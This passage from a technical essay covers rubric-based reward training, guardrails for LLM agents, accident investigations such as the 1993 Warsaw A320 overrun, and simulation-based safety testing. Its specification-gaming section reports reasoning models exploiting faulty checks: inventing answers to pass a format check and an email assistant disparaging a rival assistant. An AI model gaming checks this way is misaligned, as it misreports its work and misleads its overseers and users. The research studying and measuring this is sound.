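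Grader errors also contributed to this result. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a model from the same family as the training grader accepted the trained model's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it, up from about a quarter before training.

Appropriateness fell in science and dialogue but rose in writing, where two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, among pairs with a clear winner, one of those judges preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other 90%. Whether training appears to have helped can therefore depend on which model is used as the independent judge.

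### Changing how the rule combines criteria

In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, similar to the change of about one point from paraphrasing an answer.

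One alternative is to join related criteria with "and", so that a group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has four criteria of weight w, and the answer meets each with a probability that doesn't depend on the others. Under a weighted sum, making one criterion certain instead of impossible adds w to the expected total. With "and", it adds 4w multiplied by the probability that the answer meets the other three:

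- If each of the others has a probability of 0.5, the gain is 4w × 0.5³ = 0.5w.
- If each has a probability of 0.9, the gain is 4w × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9w.

The reward for an isolated fragment falls, and the reward for completing a group rises. The study compared this with other remedies on the medical task, with three training runs for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Score on detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
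| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped with "and" | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the model close to its untrained state.

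None of the remedies in the table restored appropriateness to its original level. The grouped rewards still add the groups' scores together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The researchers also tried combining the whole rubric into one group, which gives a single pass or fail, much like a temporal formula. Appropriateness was 36.9, but in about two-thirds of cases all the model's answers to the same prompt got the same reward, which gave the training algorithm nothing to learn from.

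The weights can cause trouble even when the rubric includes the right criterion. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that the total score for chat answers kept rising during training while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. The grader registered this, so the fault was in the combining rule, which let gains on more heavily weighted criteria outweigh the decline.

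One experiment compared answers separately on each broad aspect of quality, such as factual reliability or communication style, and gave every aspect equal weight. On a chat benchmark, the untrained model had a win rate of 61.8%. Training with the ordinary rubric reward raised this to a peak of 70.8%, but the win rate averaged only 67.4% over the last third of training. With equal weights, it peaked at 74.3% and averaged 72.5% over the same period. The total rubric score rose at about the same rate under both methods, so slower learning doesn't explain the improvement.

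Even with the ordinary reward, the model finished training better than it started on all four of Xia and colleagues' benchmarks, including one made up of science questions with known answers. Training on rubrics can therefore be useful even when performance declines from its peak. Another approach, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

### Specification gaming by reasoning models

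A model can also exploit a check it never saw in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied this in eight settings. Three involved coding tools or programming problems, and the others involved customer service, sorting email, recording sales and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In each, a model could score well by doing something its developers or users would not want.

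Some of these settings closely resemble a definition gap. In the data-entry task, one file that should describe a piece of work is empty. The check tests only whether every task has an answer in the right format, so an invented answer passes. The check works as written, but its designers assumed that a correctly formatted answer would come from doing the task. In the programming problems, the detector itself is faulty because the researchers deliberately gave one test a wrong expected result. Any solution that passes every test must therefore get something wrong.

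In two settings, the researchers used a comparison to rule out innocent explanations. For example, an email assistant might tell its user to ignore a message about a rival assistant because it gives that advice about many messages. The researchers therefore counted only how much more often it gave the advice for that message than for a similar one about an unrelated product.

Every frontier model tested exploited the check at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models all date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

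The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair exploited the checks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. The researchers had no access to the frontier models' training data, so they could not tell how much of those models' behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded.

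Reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison exploited the checks more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two changes to the instructions:

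- **Permission to give up.** In the three settings with an impossible task, they told the model that it could skip the task or stop. This brought the data-entry rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well on the programming problems. Across the three settings, rates dropped sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others.
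- **A ban on the particular exploit.** This reduced the average rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little on the programming problems.

The second change requires designers to know the exploit in advance, so the researchers expect it to help less in real use, where nobody can list every unintended way to pass a check.

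### Temporal contracts over tool calls

Some systems use temporal rules to supervise language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a customer database or a payment service. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, Agent-C. Its propositions concern the inputs and outputs of each tool call and the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. One rule requires the agent to look up a customer by email before it opens an order, and the result must match the order's owner. Agent-C checks each proposed call before it runs and makes the model generate another if the call would break a rule.

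Agent-C raised conformance to the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These figures measure agreement with the formula, which Agent-C enforces by design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully completed 75.2% of tasks while following the rules, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%. Both rates were a few points higher than without Agent-C, but many tasks still failed despite full conformance. Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. An agent that refunds the wrong item to the right card satisfies that rule but does not do what the customer asked.

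*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which translates rules written in finite-trace LTL into automata. The propositions in these rules test which tool the agent called, whether text matches a pattern, what permissions the caller has, and running totals such as the number of calls. Each test is deterministic, so the same recorded events always produce the same labels.

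Both groups argue against relying on a language model for these judgments. Kamath and colleagues object that such checks offer no formal guarantee. In one of their tests, an agent supervised by a language-model guardrail disclosed order details before authenticating the user. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model's verdicts are partly random and hard to reproduce, especially about safety. Deterministic tests also take far less time per call, and the same contract can block an action before it happens or evaluate a recorded run afterwards.

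This is a good reason to use deterministic propositions where an exact test exists. Checking whether a refund is within its limit only requires comparing two numbers, so using a language model would only add a chance of error. If the test is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time, which makes the mistake easier to reproduce and fix. But "refuses politely" has no exact test, because a text pattern can establish only that an answer contains certain words. For such criteria, designers have to accept either a grader's errors or a cruder definition.

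ContrAgent also distinguishes a failed assumption about the environment from a violation by the agent, so it does not record a vacuously satisfied contract as an ordinary success. If a contract requires that a response eventually follow a trigger, ContrAgent can report a missing response only when the session ends.

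## Accidents in which the components worked as specified

Engineers also write rules over sensor readings by hand, for aircraft, spacecraft and cars whose control systems don't train while in use. Accident investigators sometimes find that such a system reached a state where a sensor reading did not indicate the fact it was meant to stand for, even though no optimizer was searching for such states. The best-documented case is the landing at Warsaw that van Lamsweerde mentioned.

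### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in a thunderstorm and ran off the end of the runway. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes three systems for slowing the aircraft: ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine exhaust forwards.

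Spoilers and reversers could be disastrous in the air, so the A320 allowed them only on the ground. Its computers had no direct reading of "on the ground" and inferred it from the two main landing legs, one under each wing. Let C mean that a leg's shock absorber is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. Let V mean that the wheels on that leg are turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). With L and R for left and right, the conditions were:

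- The spoilers extend, if the crew has selected them, when (C_L ∧ C_R) ∨ (V_L ∧ V_R).
- The reversers deploy, if the crew has selected them, when C_L ∧ C_R.

The wheel brakes needed the wheels on both sides to be turning, but the report is inconsistent about how fast. One passage gives 72 knots, while another says this condition didn't apply and the brakes required 80% of a reference speed set by the brake computer.

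The domain assumption was that, soon after landing, an aircraft puts 6.3 tonnes on each leg or at least spins up the wheels on both sides. According to Ladkin, the pilots' manual gave the condition for the spoilers after landing only as main landing gear "touch down".

"On the ground" also has to serve two requirements that pull in opposite directions:

- G(spoilers → on ground) protects the aircraft in flight. The proposition has no negation, so its detector must never fire falsely.
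- G(on ground ∧ selected → spoilers) ensures braking after landing. The proposition is now part of a trigger, so its detector must never miss.

A higher load threshold makes a false firing less likely and a miss more likely.

### How the aircraft reached the wrong state

The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that a sudden loss of airspeed near the ground reduces lift, so pilots often approach faster to keep speed in reserve. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots.

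The tower had reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but a weather front was crossing the airport and the wind had turned. At touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, over its limit of 10. At 50 feet its airspeed was 159 knots, against a reference speed of 130. The pilot also banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched the runway first.

The flight data that the University of Bielefeld (1996) reproduced with the report show this sequence. Distances are measured from the start of the 2,800-metre runway.

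| Time (UTC) | Distance | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main leg registers contact |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose leg registers contact |
| 15:33:52 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main leg registers contact |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers reach full extension |
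| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full effect |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits an earth bank |

The aircraft travelled 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, in the nine seconds between one main landing gear leg touching down and the other. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the second leg touched down. The instructor captain, in the right-hand seat, died when the aircraft hit the bank. A passenger who had probably lost consciousness died in the smoke of the fire that followed, and 51 people were seriously injured.

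The sensors and the logic worked as their designers had specified. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, although three of its four main tyres were considerably worn. The crew could not override the conditions in an emergency.

### Why both conditions failed together

The spoiler rule had two conditions joined by "or", so meeting either one would have been enough. At Warsaw, the high landing speed prevented both from being met.

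Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots, the airspeed at first contact, the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. This left 7.3 tonnes on the ground, enough to compress one leg but not two, which together need at least 12.6 tonnes. Leyman calculated that even with the wings level, braking would have started about four seconds late, once the airspeed had fallen to about 143 knots. At the reference speed of 130 knots, the load on the ground would have been 21 tonnes, so the assumption was sound for an ordinary landing.

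The light load also affected the wheels. Tyres that press only lightly on a flooded surface can aquaplane, riding on the water without gripping, and then they don't spin up. The second alternative therefore failed in the same state as the first. Two image models trained on the same photographs have the same weakness, though here the shared error was a miss instead of a false firing. An engineer comparing the strut switch and the wheel-speed sensor on paper could easily have taken them for independent checks because they are physically different devices.

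A single weather front caused much of this combination. It produced the windshear warnings that led the crew to fly faster, the rain that flooded the runway, and the change of wind that increased the aircraft's ground speed. Because a fast approach, a strong tailwind and standing water shared a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would have given far too low an estimate of the chance of all three occurring together.

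The flight recorder marked "touchdown" by the same strut switches that the braking logic used, so its times show when each leg was compressed, not when rubber first met the runway. According to the synopsis of the official report, the left leg was not compressed enough for the computer to detect a landing, but according to the history of the flight, this leg touched the runway nine seconds after the right one. Leyman thinks that only the right main wheels and the nose wheel were on the runway for part of that time. A fully informed observer might therefore hesitate to say that an aircraft was "on the ground" when it was on one main leg and its wings were carrying most of its weight. The crew did not hesitate, and the investigators concluded that the bounce of the right leg had given them the false impression that both sides were down.

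### The logic or everything else

Höhl and Ladkin (1997) think the braking logic was probably not the main cause, although many commentators treated it as such. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. It found that the crew didn't react to the tailwind, although their instruments displayed it, and that they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. It also found that the aircraft's design affected the crew's actions, as did a manual that gave too little information about longer landing distances.

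Leyman built a model of the landing to see how much each factor mattered. Changing one factor at a time gave these stopping points, again measured from the start of the runway:

| Change | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Airspeed at 50 feet only 20 knots above reference | 2,700 m |
| Braking triggered by one main leg and the nose leg | 2,745 m |
| Normal friction for a wet runway, same braking delay | 2,910 m |
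| Tailwind at the limit of 10 knots | 2,955 m |
| No long float above the runway | 3,035 m |

Only two of these changes would have stopped the aircraft on the runway. In his discussion, Leyman gives 2,510 metres as the result of changing the braking logic, but according to his table that figure also assumes normal friction. On the flooded runway, different logic would have stopped the aircraft with just 55 metres to spare, a thin margin for a model that relies partly on values Leyman calls "guesstimated". The model does fit the known facts well. It puts the aircraft at 70 knots after 2,828 metres, against 2,830 in reality. The official report estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway, which implies a similar stopping point.

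The factors interact more than the table suggests. At a lower airspeed, the wings would have carried less weight, both legs would have compressed and the delay would have disappeared. With the airspeed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual, Leyman gets 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and triggered the spoilers, for a total of about 2,350 metres. So the speed and the water contributed to the delay, and all three contributed to the overrun.

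Ladkin notes that Leyman was once a chief engineer at British Aerospace and worked on the A320's landing gear. Leyman criticizes the design even though he had some reason to defend it. He calculates that the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's limit was 20 knots above that speed, and Airbus's own was 15. He considers the 3-knot margin over Lufthansa's limit insufficient in gusty weather.

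Höhl and Ladkin used a stricter method to analyze the causes. For each event, they asked whether the next one would still have happened without it, with everything else kept as close to the same as possible. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a later textbook chapter, applies the same test to 19 causal statements from the report and marks two as matters of design. One concerns the uncompressed leg, and the other concerns the wheel brakes and the use of full flaps.

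The test also identifies the earth bank as a cause. An aircraft that leaves a runway at 72 knots may stop in the grass with little harm, but this one hit a bank that the airport authority had built for radio equipment 90 metres beyond the runway's end. The collision killed the captain and started the fire. Yet the report lists neither the bank nor the runway surface as a cause, and its only recommendation about the bank was that the official guide for pilots should describe it. Höhl and Ladkin point out that the Polish authorities controlled both the bank and the runway surface and were also responsible for the report.

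This kind of test can't rank the causes, because all the necessary factors are equally necessary. Designers can ask which factors they are able to change and what drawbacks each change would have. Leyman understood that Lufthansa temporarily advised using less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus later made the aircraft shed part of its lift immediately on touchdown while keeping enough to take off again. The second change particularly suits an uncertain label, because when the aircraft has probably landed but might not have, a partial response does little harm if the label is wrong. The Main Commission instead asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which would help when the system fails to detect a landing but would also let a crew deploy the spoilers in the air.

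### Mars Polar Lander, 3 December 1999

The computers at Warsaw failed to register a landing, whereas NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably registered one while it was still descending.

For Mars Polar Lander, the proposition was "landed". According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (SpaceNews), a magnetic sensor in each of the three legs was meant to detect contact with the surface and start the shutdown of the descent engines. The false assumption was that a signal from a leg meant contact. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the spacecraft still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could produce a brief signal. The software stored that signal. At about 40 metres, it started to act on touchdown signals, found the stored one and cut the engines. *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* (Los Angeles Times) puts the shutdown at about 130 feet (40 metres) and the impact speed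 at about 50 miles an hour.

Some of this fault lies in the temporal layer. The engines should stop when a leg is currently touching the ground, but the software effectively checked whether a leg had ever seemed to touch it. This check is the past-time form of "eventually", so one false label was enough to stop the engines.

Nobody can confirm that this happened, because the project had decided against sending data during the descent, according to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). In the testimony, the board cites "compelling evidence" for an early shutdown, but it also lists six other plausible causes, including an unsurvivable landing site and a parachute that fell on the lander, and says it can't rule them out. The newspaper's "almost certainly" is stronger than the board's wording.

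It's also only partly true that the components worked as specified. The sensors produced brief signals that engineers already knew about from ground tests. A requirement for the whole spacecraft barred the software from using touchdown data until late in the descent, but it didn't mention the signals, and the programmers didn't account for them. *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (Route Fifty, 2000) reports missing code and inadequate software testing. Judged by the spacecraft's requirements, the software had a bug, but its programmers were working only from the software's own requirements, which no longer included the reason for the rule.

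### Two driverless-car crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such crashes, published its findings in 2019.

The relevant proposition was "this object will cross the car's path". The car's sensors measured the object's position, and its software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away. The software predicted her path from her past positions and her assigned class, such as vehicle or bicycle, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever the class changed. This rule makes some sense if an object's class rarely changes, but the software switched her class repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and so repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.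 It never classed her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

About 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Another rule then delayed hard braking for one second because the developers were worried about false alarms.

The system discarded the history and delayed for one second, as designed, but most people would call it an error that the classifier labeled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The operator in the driver's seat was meant to be a safeguard, and the safety board named her failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's safety culture and its inadequate assessment of the risks.

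The second crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was supposed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

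The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. Cruise released the firm's report in late January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the car had misjudged where the woman was at the moment of impact and had classified a frontal collision as a side collision. If it had classified the collision as frontal, it would have stayed where it was. The rule to pull over had a sound purpose, to clear the traffic lane, but it depended on there being nobody under the car after a side collision.

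The Cruise accident fits the pattern less well than the Warsaw one. The collision detector reported the wrong type of collision, and the car's perception system had also failed to track the woman properly, even though a side camera showed her legs. These errors count as breakdowns if Cruise had promised that its detectors would handle a person thrown against the car, and as use outside the validated region if it had not. But even the correct collision type would have been a poor proxy for whether someone was under the car, because a side impact can also trap a person. The rule needed a proposition such as "nobody is under the car" and a sensor able to check it.

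### What accident reports can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to show that a seam failure can happen in a deployed system that experts designed and regulators approved. Warsaw is the best example because the recorders preserved the labels, speeds and times. In terms of the relation W, S ⊢ R from requirements engineering, the logic met its specification S, but part of W was false for a fast landing on a flooded runway.

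Accident reports don't show how often such failures happen, though. Investigators write them after something has gone badly wrong, so they leave out landings where the spoilers deployed late but the runway was long enough. The aircraft at Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights, but dividing one accident by that number wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the aircraft's flights were counted only because it had an accident. The four cases here were also picked out from among many accidents in which a part broke or a person made a mistake, so they can't show what share of all accidents are seam failures.

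These accidents also don't show what happens under optimization. Nobody rewarded the pilots for compressing a strut, and the lander's software did not improve with practice. An agent that gains from a false label would plausibly find the gap between the label and the real event more often than it occurs by accident. An agent that bears the consequences of the real outcome could instead learn to avoid the gap, for instance by putting both wheels down firmly on a wet runway.

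The reports show that ordinary procedures can steer people towards the states where a detector is weak, even without learning, so unoptimized behaviour is not necessarily random. The Warsaw crew flew fast because a manual advised it in windshear, and windshear often comes with the rain that makes a fast landing dangerous.

An airline would need data on uneventful landings to estimate how often the braking logic responds late. Many airliners record such data on a quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine flight checks. An analyst could count how often the second main leg registers contact several seconds after the first, but would need a signal other than the strut switches to find out when the wheels touched.

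## What whole-system tests and human review can catch

Flight recordings cover only the landings that crews happened to make. In a simulator, engineers can search for bad landings before anyone is at risk. One such search, called falsification, simulates a closed loop, in which the controller's actions affect what its sensors read next, and looks for a starting state and a series of inputs that make the run violate a temporal requirement.

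### Searching a simulation for collisions

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL to quantities such as distance and speed. STL gives each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For the requirement that the distance to an obstacle always stays above zero, the value is the smallest distance during the run. A search program can change the inputs a little at a time, keeping the changes that lower this value, until a run's value falls below zero.

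Their main example is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. Radar measures the distance to an obstacle up to 30 metres away. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and an image classifier, which puts the braking system into a warning mode when it detects something ahead. The inputs are the car's initial speed (up to 40 mph), its initial distance from a stationary car (up to 60 metres) and every picture the camera could take. Nobody can search that many pictures, so the method narrows them down:

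1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one, and find the combinations of speed and distance that avoid a collision. Better image recognition can't prevent the collisions that remain.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong, and repeat the calculation.
3. Take the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but not with the always-wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's errors could matter.
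4. Look for errors that the real classifier makes in that region. The researchers generated pictures of a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness.
5. Put the real classifier back and simulate the whole system at the points where it erred.

AlexNet, a well-known image network, often missed a car in the middle of the road, although it recognized cars in either lane. When the picture was dim and the obstacle car was in the middle, an approaching car that started 40 metres away at 25 mph crashed, as did one that started 45 metres away at 27 mph. When the researchers moved the obstacle to one side in the second case, AlexNet recognized it and the approaching car stopped with about 9 metres to spare.

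Other errors did no harm. At 25 mph and 45 metres, the braking system still had enough room despite the classifier's mistake, and the car stopped nearly 8 metres short. A second network, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, where the system uses radar anyway. A test of the classifier alone would count all these errors equally.

In a second simulator, Dreossi and colleagues examined the classifier without first comparing extremes. The classifier had to recognize cows on the road, and it was right on 95% of its validation images. The team still found a cluster of cow positions, angles and colours that it missed, and most of the drives they simulated with those images ended in a collision.

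A classifier that errs intermittently may be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. The software in the Uber test car discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, so a classifier that kept switching may have done more harm than one that stuck to a single wrong class. Comparing only perfect recognition with an always-wrong classifier can therefore miss states where intermittent errors cause a crash. Dreossi and colleagues note that the method also works without the always-wrong classifier, by treating every combination that is safe with perfect recognition as uncertain. This avoids missing those states but leaves more combinations to search.

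The requirement in these tests refers to the simulator's distance, not the classifier's output, so the search evaluates the observer's trace T(r). A team whose agent trains on detector labels could search more directly for seam failures, meaning runs where D(r) satisfies the formula and T(r) doesn't. For the delivery robot, the simulator would record where the customer's parcel actually is. Yes-or-no labels give such a search little guidance, because no run counts as "nearly delivered". The team would probably need to use the image model's confidence as well.

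### Finding more failures and tracing their causes

Some recent work tries to find failures faster. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that predicts where a simulated car could go next, picks out moments when it comes close to failing, and tests small variations of them. In the CARLA driving simulator, Foresee exposed about 129% more failures than a random search and 38% more than an existing failure predictor, and took less time than either.

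Finding more collisions doesn't show engineers which part of the system to repair. *MoDitector* (2025) points out that driving systems can tolerate many errors in a single module, and that ordinary searches may mostly find failures caused by the weakest module. It therefore searches for collisions caused by a module the tester chooses, such as perception. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that engineers still find it hard to link a system failure to one module's output at a particular moment.

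One way to establish the link is to run each scenario twice, with and without a perception error, as *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does. Its simulator has no cameras, so the test program corrupts the true positions of the car and surrounding traffic before the driving policy receives them. The paper calls this a proxy for degraded perception. Such a test can show which errors would be dangerous, but it can't show whether a real camera would make them.

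Falsification can also be used in training. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses it to train a policy that steers ships, and reports compliance in encounters where a traffic rule applied, a measure that excludes vacuous satisfaction.

### Calculating risk from measured error rates

Falsification finds individual bad runs but doesn't measure how likely they are. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates such probabilities for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller steers accordingly.

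The researchers divided positions into five zones and headings into three. They then replaced the camera and the network with two confusion matrices, tables of how often the network gives each answer for each true zone or heading. They filled these in from 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was heading left, TaxiNet was correct in 95.7% of images. When it was heading right, TaxiNet was correct in only 51.6% and reported a straight heading in 37.7%.

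These percentages, combined with the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement, give the probability of moving from any state to any other. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that, within a given number of steps, the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

This improves on an average over a test set because it separates the error rate in each state, e(s), from the share of steps spent there, d(s). Păsăreanu and colleagues measure e(s) from images and derive d(s) from the controller, so if engineers change the controller, they can recalculate d(s) without collecting new images.

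But e(s) then has to be constant within each zone. The analysis assumes that the test images are representative and that the distribution of images doesn't change, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call relaxing these assumptions challenging but important. A learning agent could break these assumptions without leaving a zone. If "near the gate" were one zone for the delivery robot, the confusion matrix would average over all the places to stand there, but training would favour the place with the useful shadow.

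Errors that never occurred in the test images get a probability of zero. In 398 images, the aircraft was far to the left, and TaxiNet never placed it on the right. If it did, and the aircraft seemed to be heading straight, the controller would turn further left and leave the taxiway. Zero errors in 398 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. For an aircraft that is far left and heading straight, the model gives a probability of leaving the taxiway at the next step of

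0.382 × 0.021 ≈ 0.8%

which is the chance that TaxiNet reports the aircraft as centred but heading right. The unseen error could add up to half a percentage point.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but left out errors they had never observed because including them made the calculation too slow. In the one case where they could compare the intervals with and without those errors, they hardly differed. That case covered only three steps and the limit on turning, so it doesn't show whether the omission matters for longer journeys or for the risk of leaving the taxiway.

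Later researchers have tried to describe the perception errors more precisely. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also analyses TaxiNet, and still takes its probabilities from a confusion matrix on a representative dataset. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the state space into regions and calculates a limit on the perception error for each. Conformal prediction sets the limit from a sample of known errors, so that a new error stays below it with a chosen probability if it comes from the same distribution as the sample. The study applied this method to a simple simulated car and to a small racing car with a laser scanner.

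*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model and compares the model's images with real ones that it didn't train on. The paper describes its emergency-braking benchmark as still open, so verifying even this classic example isn't routine. Any substitute for the camera has to produce images that are likely to cause the same perception errors as the real camera's. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticizes an earlier approach for offering no formal guarantee connecting the actual perception errors to safety.

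### What a second statement of the intent leaves out

All these tests depend on a second statement of what should happen, based on data that doesn't come from the detectors, such as the simulator's distance or the aircraft's true position. They can therefore expose a collision that the camera missed, but not a violation that the second statement also omits.

The braking requirement is only that the distance to the obstacle ahead stays above zero. A car that brakes sharply for a shadow and gets hit from behind satisfies it, as does a car that never moves. The delivery robot's pedestrian run would pass in a simulator that registers contact only at the bumper. It would fail if the simulator also modeled the tray and somebody had put pedestrians beside the robot. The street run can occur in simulation only if parcels can fall off the tray and other couriers' parcels can lie on doorsteps. Luo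 and colleagues' check on reward models before training also depends on somebody thinking to label the wrong drawer.

The result doesn't show the designers that a requirement is missing. Synthesis has the same problem. In an example from Kress-Gazit and Torfah, the tool returns a controller that gives one process priority whenever both make a request at once, although nobody specified that. Finding no violation with a falsification tool doesn't reveal missing requirements either.

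Using several simulators helps filter out failures caused by the quirks of one. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in three simulators. But if only one of the three renders shadows realistically, this rule could discard a real failure that depends on shadows. If none of them simulates parcels falling off, a robot that drops parcels will appear safe in all three.

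### Detectors that decline to answer

A detector could also abstain when conditions differ from those in which its builders validated it. Designers then have to decide how the formula should treat a missing answer. Under the one-sided transfer condition, the safe choice for the original delivery formula is to count a missing "delivered" as false and a missing "contact" as true. The robot would gain nothing from places where its detectors abstain, so training would steer it away from them. If the designers instead ignored the steps with missing answers, the robot could keep a collision from being counted by driving where the contact detector abstains.

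This protects the formula only if the detector abstains at the right times. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a guard that checks TaxiNet's internal activity for patterns linked to large errors. They had found the patterns in a separate set of 5,554 images. Of the 11,108 test images, the guard rejected 1,983, and the accuracy of the heading estimates rose from 70% to 76%. Comparing the published counts before and after the check shows how much its performance varied:

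| True heading | Wrong heading estimates rejected | Correct heading estimates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 of 91 | 108 of 2,010 |
| Straight | 774 of 2,287 | 723 of 4,748 |
| Right | 367 of 955 | 9 of 1,017 |
| All | 1,143 of 3,333 (34%) | 840 of 7,775 (11%) |

The guard was quite selective when the aircraft was heading right, but when it was heading left, the guard discarded 108 correct estimates to remove two wrong ones. The guard checked for large errors in either heading or position, so some of the rejected images may have had a correct heading but a badly wrong position, in which case the table somewhat understates the guard's value. Even so, the guard let through about two-thirds of the wrong headings.

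After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat each picture as having an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of aborting is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in a hundred million. They take this low probability as evidence that the fail-safe mechanism works well. However, ten pictures of the same place in the same light will probably tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, the system would abort in 17.9% of cases.

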